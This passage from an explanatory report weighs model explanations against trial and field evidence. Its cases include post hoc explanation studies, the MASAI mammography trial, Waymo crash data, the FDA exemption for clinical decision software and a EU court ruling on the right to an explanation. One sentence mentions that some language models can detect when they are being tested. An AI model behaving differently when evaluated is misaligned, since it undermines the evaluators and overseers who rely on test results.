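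These participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so doctors might do better with a medical model. They were also checking single outputs, whereas the pneumonia team was studying a model before anyone used it. Readable weights helped with that kind of study even here, because the researchers could see that the model overvalued bathrooms and so knew what kind of apartment to invent. The experiments therefore support having specialists examine a readable model before approval, rather than relying on a busy nurse to find its faults one patient at a time.

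### Post hoc explanations and unsuspected cues

If a hospital needs an opaque model, its evaluators might hope to find such faults with post hoc explanations. Rudin mentions a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine. She claims that even an explainable model would have revealed this. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people would notice a misleading cue they had no reason to suspect.

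They planted cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to an image made the model switch to the answer associated with that cue more than 85% of the time.

Heat maps generally highlighted a visible tag in images that contained one, but they were unreliable for the blur. They also highlighted the tag for models that did not rely on it. The researchers scored how closely each map matched a map of the tag alone, with 1 for a perfect match. In the dog photographs, maps from faulty models scored between 0.71 and 0.88, and maps from models that did not rely on the tag scored between 0.73 and 0.81, so a person who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which kind of model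 they had.

In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed model. The researchers told some of them about possible misleading cues. Some saw heat maps, others saw scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, and others saw the training images that had most influenced it. The table gives median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

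| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Heat maps** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Concept scores** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Training images** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. Among people who had not been warned about the cues, explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, so Adebayo and colleagues are slightly too harsh in concluding that none of the methods worked for this group. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and an evaluator who gives it may still approve the model. Concept scores also can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of, because the user has to name each concept in advance.

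*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. Its test compares explanations from models with and without the cue, but a hospital usually has only one model and doesn't know which kind it has.

More recent tests on audio models are encouraging. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in the training data of a model that recognises emotions in speech. Explanations located the coughs well, with an average AUC of 0.92. The paper concludes that they would reveal the problem to a developer who didn't know about it, but it did not test this. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) automates more of the search by finding sounds that recur across many explanations and describing them in words. Its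 method clearly identified three of the four planted cues that models relied on, described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. This small test suggests that explanations are more useful for finding faults when a program compares many of them than when a person looks at a few.

Unlike a hospital tag, asthma is a medical feature with a name. An attribution for one of the old neural networks might have listed it as lowering a patient's risk, and a doctor could have recognised the mistake without suspecting it beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, so their results don't rule this out.

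### Testing the advice in a trial

The main alternative to reading a model is to test what happens to patients when doctors use it. Cooper and colleagues considered randomly sending patients home or to hospital, which would have produced ideal data but been unethical because some severely ill people would have lost care they needed. They instead suggested randomly choosing which doctors could use the model. The trial would support the model if those doctors treated more patients at home and their patients did at least as well.

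A trial like this can reveal a fault that nobody suspects, but only if it is large enough and measures the right thing. In the worked example, following the model raises the overall death rate from 10.75% to 11.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, investigators would need about 76,000 patients in each group. If they compared only the patients the model rates low-risk, they would need about 1,500 such patients in each group, which means enrolling about 4,400 per group. About 20 asthma patients would die during that smaller trial because of the model's advice.

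In practice, many doctors would ignore the advice and admit asthma patients anyway, so the trial might find no harm.

Trials can also take too long. Most deaths from pneumonia occur within weeks, but a prediction that somebody will be arrested within two years takes at least two years to test, and the model or the courts may have changed by then. When outcomes are known soon enough and investigators know of no serious danger to participants, a large trial may be feasible, as it has been for AI in breast cancer screening. The pneumonia team knew of a danger because they had read the asthma rule, so they could not ethically have tested that advice on patients without correcting it first.

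## Mammography screening accepted on trial results

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two radiologists normally read each one, but breast radiologists are in short supply. Researchers at Lund University wanted to know whether an AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. They knew of no danger like the asthma rule, so they could run a large randomised trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

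### The AI's part in reading a mammogram

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The women noticed no difference, because the AI was used only after the X-ray. A commercial program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

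The program also marked suspicious findings on the image for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. These marks are part of the program's output, not an explanation of it, though they are easy to confuse with heat maps. A mark shows the location of a suspected cancer but not what made that spot suspicious.

Researchers can test whether an AI marks the right place on a mammogram without knowing anything about its reasoning. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues ran an AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 women whose cancers were found after a screening had missed them. Two radiologists then judged whether the AI had located the cancer correctly. In daily work, a radiologist can check a mark by looking at the tissue.

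MASAI can't show how much the marks helped, because radiologists in the AI group received the scores and marks together. But screening with AI also did better than conventional reading in a study where radiologists didn't see the AI's results as they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if the AI's risk score passed a set limit, the examination went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it.

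### Cancers found and cancers missed

Screening misses some cancers, which doctors then diagnose before the next round. These interval cancers are typically more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Their rate was MASAI's main outcome, and the researchers counted them for up to two years after screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
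| **Interval cancers, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found. With AI support it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The rise was statistically significant and did not come from recalling many more healthy women. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 1.5% of each group had a false alarm. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings, roughly 112 for every 100 women instead of 200.

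There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and they succeeded because 1.18 is below 1.20. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which goes beyond this evidence.

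Finding more cancers also does not necessarily help more patients. With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the others would have been found at the next screening. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without benefiting anyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls such overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation for the increase, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. Neither finding shows that fewer women will die of breast cancer, which would take much longer to establish.

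A health authority can weigh all of this without knowing how Transpara calculates its scores. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the results don't support letting the program read alone. They also come from one country's screening programme. England has now launched its own trial, which should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

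### Eye screening without a doctor

Some programs do work without a clinician interpreting the images. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised one such program, IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the program recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

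The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the program's results with those of an expert reading centre. The program caught 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The investigators had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

In later use, the results of such programs have depended as much on clinics as on algorithms. When Google tried a similar system in Thailand, the system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, partly because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. In an American trial with young people, everyone offered an autonomous test at a diabetes appointment completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. An explanation of the model's reasoning would not have revealed the problem with the photographs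 or the increase in completed examinations.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for more than half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Since 2019, philosophers of medicine have debated whether cases like these show that medicine shouldn't demand explanations from AI in general.

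The argument is that engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the relevant causes, while doctors know far less about the causes of disease. A convincing medical explanation is therefore often wrong, and a careful trial deserves more trust than the theory behind the treatment. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because more of them were developing cancer and dying than in the control group.

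If explanations are this unreliable, a hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate opaque one accepts more misdiagnoses for little benefit. The proposed alternative is to approve each system only for tasks on which it has been validated, preferably in a trial against standard care, and to keep auditing it afterwards. On this view, the pneumonia model's problem was that nobody had validated it for deciding who could go home. That is a fair description, but the researchers found out which patients were in danger by reading one of a model's rules.

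The comparison with drugs is imperfect because software changes, whereas aspirin is always the same molecule. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 and found that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. A hospital that installs version 2.1 is using a program that MASAI did not test. This update seems to be an improvement, but the next one might not be, and a new X-ray machine can change the images even if the program stays the same.

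This is a good reason to retest software, though not necessarily to explain it. The comparison of versions was performance evidence, and it used old mammograms with known outcomes, so nobody had to wait two years for results. But it couldn't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Knowing something about the mechanism would also help evaluators decide which changes call for a new test. Pharmacologists can often predict that two drugs will interact because they know how the liver breaks them down, even if they don't know how either drug relieves symptoms. Evaluators of an opaque image model usually can't make similar predictions about which scanner settings will disrupt it.

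Other critics reply that a prediction helps patients only if doctors interpret it properly and patients act on it, so a less accurate but readable model might lead to better health. This is possible, but a trial can test it because it is a claim about outcomes. MASAI measured what the radiologists and the program achieved together.

A trial can't resolve the concern that doctors will be unable to explain an AI's recommendations to their patients. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch expect that once AI is more accurate than doctors, doctors will be professionally obliged to align their verdicts with it, even though its calculations are often beyond human understanding. A doctor could then tell a patient how often the AI is right, but not why it recommends a particular treatment. The concern is less pressing in screening, because doctors base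 treatment on the further tests that follow a suspicious mammogram.

### How much a clean record can prove

Performance evidence has another limit, which applies even to a system that never changes. Suppose a system has handled n independent cases without a failure, and its true failure rate is p. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we can set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

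(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. MASAI had about 53,000 women in its AI group, so a harm that none of them suffered could still affect up to one woman in about 18,000. This limit is precise enough for most decisions about screening, but some systems have to be much safer per use.

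Cars are an example, because fatal crashes are very rare per mile. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for human drivers in the United States at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. Treating each mile as an independent trial, a developer who wants to show that its cars cause less than one death per 100 million miles needs

n = 3 / (1/100,000,000) = 300 million miles

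without a single death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles. No company could drive that far before releasing its first cars, so this evidence can come only from public roads.

### The driverless record so far

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

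| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any reported injury** | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| **Airbag deployed in any vehicle** | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| **Serious injury or death** | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row works out to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, which is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo said in an earlier update that it doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles, at the lower end of the range for human drivers. If one was fatal, the bound is about 1.75, which is above that range. National rates are also an imperfect standard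 because they include freeways and snowy roads, which Waymo's comparison doesn't cover.

Safety improvements can be shown much sooner with more common outcomes. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show an improvement. Concluding that deaths will also fall requires assuming that whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths. Waymo supports this assumption by pointing out that its system is designed to avoid major causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and distraction. This very general explanation of the system's behavior partly makes up for having too few miles to measure deaths directly. Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced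 the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulation is.

Changing software is a problem here as well, since Waymo's total combines miles from many versions. The company added about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, a single version would have to stay in use unchanged for about a year and a half to accumulate 300 million miles. Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough before release, using a set of tests and arguments called a safety case. It then uses the road data to check whether that process worked, not as proof that the new version is safe enough.

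Most of these figures come from the company that sells the rides, but an independent analysis reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These made up 22% of the 736 public-road crashes examined, which involved several companies. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all such crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, based on a small sample.

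Counting every crash regardless of fault avoids disputes about blame, but it also includes crashes that no driver could have prevented. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and finds that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A single crash like this could noticeably change an estimated death rate without showing anything about the quality of the software.

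### Conditions for relying on the record

Performance evidence works well in mammography partly because doctors agree on what counts as a mistake. Further tests show whether a woman has cancer, and cancer registries record later diagnoses. Injuries and airbag deployments are similarly clear outcomes. It is harder to judge whether a sepsis alarm was correct once doctors have treated the patient.

A trial also needs enough follow-up. MASAI's interim analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). It couldn't show whether sending most mammograms to a single radiologist had increased the number of dangerous cancers missed. The researchers could answer that only after two years of follow-up, when they had counted the interval cancers.

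Both systems also handle many similar cases, under conditions close to those of the test. Unlike some language models, a mammography program cannot detect that it is being tested, so there is little reason to expect it to behave differently after the trial. The software, equipment or patients can still change, so someone has to keep monitoring the results.

Monitoring can reveal a problem sooner when more women are screened. At MASAI's detection rate, a programme that screens 50,000 women a year with AI support should find about 320 cancers, and chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about 18. A drop of 15%, or 48 cancers, would stand out within a year. A clinic that screens 5,000 women a year should find about 32, give or take 6, and might not notice a problem until it was missing a third of them. Small clinics would need to pool their results to monitor AI-supported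 screening properly.

Monitoring can also start from a single event. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Investigators can't determine from an 82% reduction in injury crashes whether the car was driving cautiously enough for a street near a school. They need to know what the car detected and how it responded. If it responded badly, engineers will need to find out why before they can fix the problem.

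US rules require driverless car companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates, and IIHS concludes that the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

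## The US exemption for clinical software whose basis a doctor can review

US law generally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, so the makers of IDx-DR needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for their eye-screening program. But in December 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from FDA review, partly on the condition that the doctors can review the basis of its advice themselves.

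### The four criteria

The exemption is in the 21st Century Cures Act. The agency's current guidance for developers, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
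3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, such as a doctor or nurse, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion excludes every program that reads X-rays, mammograms or retinal photographs, however good its explanations are. FDA says it has regulated such products as devices for many years. Software can still use what a person or an approved device has already concluded from an image or signal. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, as does a single blood glucose result, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor counts as a pattern, so software that analyzes it is excluded. This boundary happens to match the argument by Cinà and colleagues that a doctor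 can make sense of an entry in a patient's record but not of a single pixel.

### What developers should disclose

The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in other ways, but FDA recommends that they give doctors the following information in plain language.

| Information | What a doctor can judge from it |
|---|---|
| **Purpose, intended users and patients** | Whether the software is meant for this patient |
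| **Required inputs and their quality** | Whether the right data went in |
| **General approach, such as an expert panel, statistical modelling or AI** | What kind of method produced the recommendation |
| **Data behind the software** | Whether those patients resemble the doctor's own |
| **Results of validation studies** | How well the software works, and for which groups that is unknown |
| **Relevant details of this patient, including missing or unexpected data** | Whether there is a reason to doubt this recommendation |

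The "basis" of a recommendation therefore includes performance evidence as well as reasons, but not an account of the model's internals, so even an opaque model could qualify. In the transcript of an FDA online meeting for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official says that software built on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review.

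FDA expects some reasons for each recommendation. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's records and the radiologist's report. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and disclosed a summary of its performance. It still fails the fourth criterion, partly because doctors can't see which variables most influenced a recommendation. FDA doesn't say how accurate a list of those variables would have to be, so a plausible but inaccurate one might pass.

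Two other examples show how the exemption can depend on disclosure. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program meets the fourth criterion because it provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it doesn't meet the criterion. FDA can classify both without knowing which gives better advice, and it sets no minimum accuracy for exempt software. Doctors or their hospitals have to decide whether the validation results are good enough.

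Information about a model's data can reveal a danger that validation results don't show. The pneumonia model that linked asthma to lower risk would have had reassuring test results. But a doctor who knew that every patient in its data had been treated in hospital would have had reason to question its advice to send an asthma patient home.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because, according to FDA, a health professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation. FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, since people can't adequately consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary, calls this reasoning controversial. Doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and FDA's only source for the claim about automation bias is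 a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. That paper is weak support for a claim about doctors today, but the point about time holds without it, because a doctor who has one minute to decide can't spend five minutes reviewing a recommendation first.

FDA lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, so the hospital's opaque sepsis program would not be exempt. A program that calculated the eight-item score and sounded an alarm would not be exempt either, even though every nurse could read the score, because an alarm calls for a quick decision.

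Sepsis alarms also fail the third criterion, because they give a specific diagnosis instead of options to consider. FDA's 2022 guidance applied this criterion strictly, treating software as a device if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The law firm Covington points out that developers seemed to have to offer a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate.

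Under the 2026 guidance, such software still fails the third criterion. However, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA can withdraw this leniency. FDA also hasn't explained how developers should establish that only one option is appropriate.

The guidance illustrates the new policy with pairs of similar programs. At the industry meeting, FDA officials said which criteria the regulated programs fail.

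| Software | FDA's approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test** | Doesn't enforce device rules | One appropriate output, and other criteria met |
| **Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours** | Regulates as a device | Fails the fourth criterion |
| **Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings** | Doesn't enforce device rules | One appropriate output, and other criteria met |
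| **Also analyses the image to produce those findings** | Regulates as a device | Fails the first criterion |

The two cardiovascular programs could use the same inputs, the same kind of model and the same explanation, but they differ in how soon the doctor may have to act. If a patient might have a heart attack within a day, the doctor needs to decide quickly, whereas a prediction about the next ten years leaves time to read about the validation studies and order more tests. The officials said that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still meet the fourth criterion, so the 24-hour limit is not a fixed rule. FDA has not defined when a decision becomes time-critical, and a developer can't tell from these examples how the agency would treat a prediction for the next week.

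This line means that the lenient policy covers some software whose mistakes doctors are least likely to discover through experience. Doctors find out within a day whether a 24-hour prediction came true, although treatment may have changed the outcome. They may never find out whether a ten-year prediction was right.

In the second pair, the software analyzes the radiologist's written findings instead of the image. If it suggests the wrong diagnosis, a doctor can compare that diagnosis with the findings and the relevant guideline. That check won't help if the radiologist missed something in the image, because the written findings will omit it too.

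### Whether a reviewable basis prevents overreliance

The fourth criterion concerns what developers intend doctors to be able to do, and it doesn't require evidence that doctors review the basis or that they reject bad advice when they do. FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis, but officials at the FDA meeting had no specific recommendations for such tests.

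Much of the recommended information is the same for every patient. A hospital committee could study the data sources and validation results once, before buying the software, and would probably do it more thoroughly than a doctor between appointments. The most useful information for checking a single output is about the individual patient.

How much that information helps depends on what the doctor can verify. One program in the guidance suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline. A doctor can check whether the match is right. With a cardiovascular risk score, the doctor can confirm the patient's blood pressure and smoking history but can't confirm that the risk is, say, 12%, and has to rely on the validation results. A reviewable basis should therefore protect better against overreliance when software applies a guideline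 than when it makes a statistical prediction.

The experiments with X-rays do not directly test whether the exemption works. In the hospital diagnosis experiment by Jabbour's team, heat maps did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased model, but that model analysed chest X-rays, so it would have failed the first criterion. A heat map also contains none of the information about data and validation that FDA recommends. The same limits apply to the other X-ray experiments.

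Experiments with written or numerical data are closer to the software this exemption covers. Short decision rules did not improve predictions about income or reoffending, and people who could see a model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its estimates of apartment prices. These results suggest that being able to read the basis for a recommendation isn't enough by itself, but the participants weren't doctors using medical software.

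In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025), Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, describes a study in which GPT-4 showed better clinical reasoning than physicians, but giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. Gottlieb partly blames the need to open a separate program outside the patient's record. Because the physicians gained little from a system that reasoned better than they did, overreliance can't have been the only problem. The study did not test whether reviewing the basis of advice helps doctors reject it when it is wrong.

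Several critics doubt that doctors will review much. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) argues that doctors short of time may not click through layers of explanation when a recommendation looks reasonable. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *The Lancet*, similarly argues that human oversight of medical AI often collapses into "superficial reviews and cursory approvals". Neither reports an experiment, but both fit the maze studies' finding that people check more when checking takes less effort.

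If they are right, FDA's argument about time applies to more situations than its rule covers. A doctor with a full waiting room may have only a minute to review a recommendation that isn't urgent. Some of the software that FDA treats leniently may also be used under pressure. Ranji, a hospital physician, points out in *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements* that FDA's examples include programs that recommend antibiotics or intravenous fluids, which hospital patients can need urgently.

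To make review easier, the 2026 guidance advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first. Gonzalez and Newberger think this allows less detailed disclosures than the 2022 version, which they considered almost impossible to satisfy. Doctors may be more likely to read a shorter summary, but it could leave out an important detail, such as where the patients in a model's data were treated.

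In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026), Goodman and Morgan argue that making outputs explainable and traceable is not enough. They want studies of how much information doctors need, when they need it and how software should present it. Some of these studies could be small experiments with invented patients, but others would have to follow real decisions and patients' outcomes.

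### Supporters and critics of the 2026 changes

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* welcomes the changes, arguing that they partly relax an overly restrictive policy and bring FDA closer to the wording of the law.

Gottlieb had argued for looser rules a year earlier. He said an electronic record system could count as a medical device under the 2022 guidance if it included AI that combined information from several sources, so developers might leave out useful features to avoid a costly review. He proposed that FDA let developers sell such tools if they met its standards for design and validation, and then use evidence from practice to check that the tools improved decisions. The 2026 guidance loosens the rules but doesn't add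 this later check.

Critics worry about the software that will now reach patients without review. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, agree that FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores can be dangerous if they aren't properly validated. They also find it unusual that FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. Ranji expects wider use of this software to increase automation bias and warns that new clinicians could lose skills if they depend on it for routine work.

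Covington doesn't see the change as a fundamental shift, because FDA kept most of its earlier policies. The change also makes less practical difference because enforcement was already light. According to *Bridging the gap*, a commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*, health systems know that some of the software they already use falls under FDA oversight.

FDA review is also a much weaker check than a trial like MASAI. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that FDA cleared 295 AI devices in 2025, and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them. Exempt software avoids outside scrutiny of its developer's evidence, but it probably wouldn't have had a randomised trial even if FDA had reviewed it. The article also criticises a federal plan to drop a separate disclosure rule that covers both device and non-device software. Without that rule, hospitals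 could find it harder to get the information they need to evaluate exempt software themselves.

FDA has not yet decided how these rules apply to generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that rates risk by how directly software influences or takes an action and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper leaves open which functions count as devices.

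Groups representing doctors and hospitals have responded by asking the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools, as Vaidya reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). Their request concerns regulated devices, but the argument is at least as strong for exempt software, where a doctor's review may be the only outside check.

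## Reasons owed to a person refused credit

The FDA exemption concerns what a doctor can review and gives patients no right to reasons. European data protection law gives people that right when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. A dispute over an Austrian phone contract led the EU's highest court to explain what the right covers.

### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a customer identified as CK. A phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

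CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about how it had reached its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing anything more. It had already sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

In October 2019 a federal court ruled that CK could not tell from this how the agency had arrived at her score. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new. CK sued again, and a Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was wrong. The score the agency had sent CK indicated very good credit, but according to the profile behind the refusal, she could not pay €10 a month.

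The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the agency should disclose: CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much disclosure.

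### What the company has to explain

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can usually contest an automated decision, give their own view of it and ask for a human to look at it. They can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision, so the Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation".

A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and clearly enough for people to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The company must meet it however complicated its system is. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by changing an input and running the model again, even if nobody understands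 how the model works internally.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The agency's statement about equal weighting was easy to understand, but it didn't account for a profile that contradicted CK's score. If the Vienna court confirms the contradiction, the agency has to explain it.

Customers can't tell whether a short explanation is true. The expert's list would have let CK check, but it would also have exposed the agency's formula and other people's scores. When a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the Court requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret. An official who receives the formula could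 also run CK's data through it and compare the result with what the agency told CK, though the judgment doesn't expressly require this.

These rights cover decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing, so an agency might argue that it only supplies a score and the lender decides. Baum and Laux note that in an earlier case, about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Otherwise customers could be left without an explanation, because the phone company doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency could say it didn't make the decision.

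### What an accuracy figure leaves out

If the agency had replied to CK with proof that 95% of its assessments are correct, she still wouldn't have known whether a mistake in her file caused the refusal.

Better performance evidence doesn't show an applicant whether their own refusal was a mistake. Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applications. An audit finds that staff typed in the wrong income for 100 applicants, 40 of whom were refused because of the error. The lender should use this audit to improve its data entry, but a refused applicant learns from it only that typing errors caused one refusal in 50. To find out whether theirs is one of the 40, someone has to check the income in their file and, if it is wrong, run the application again with the correct figure.

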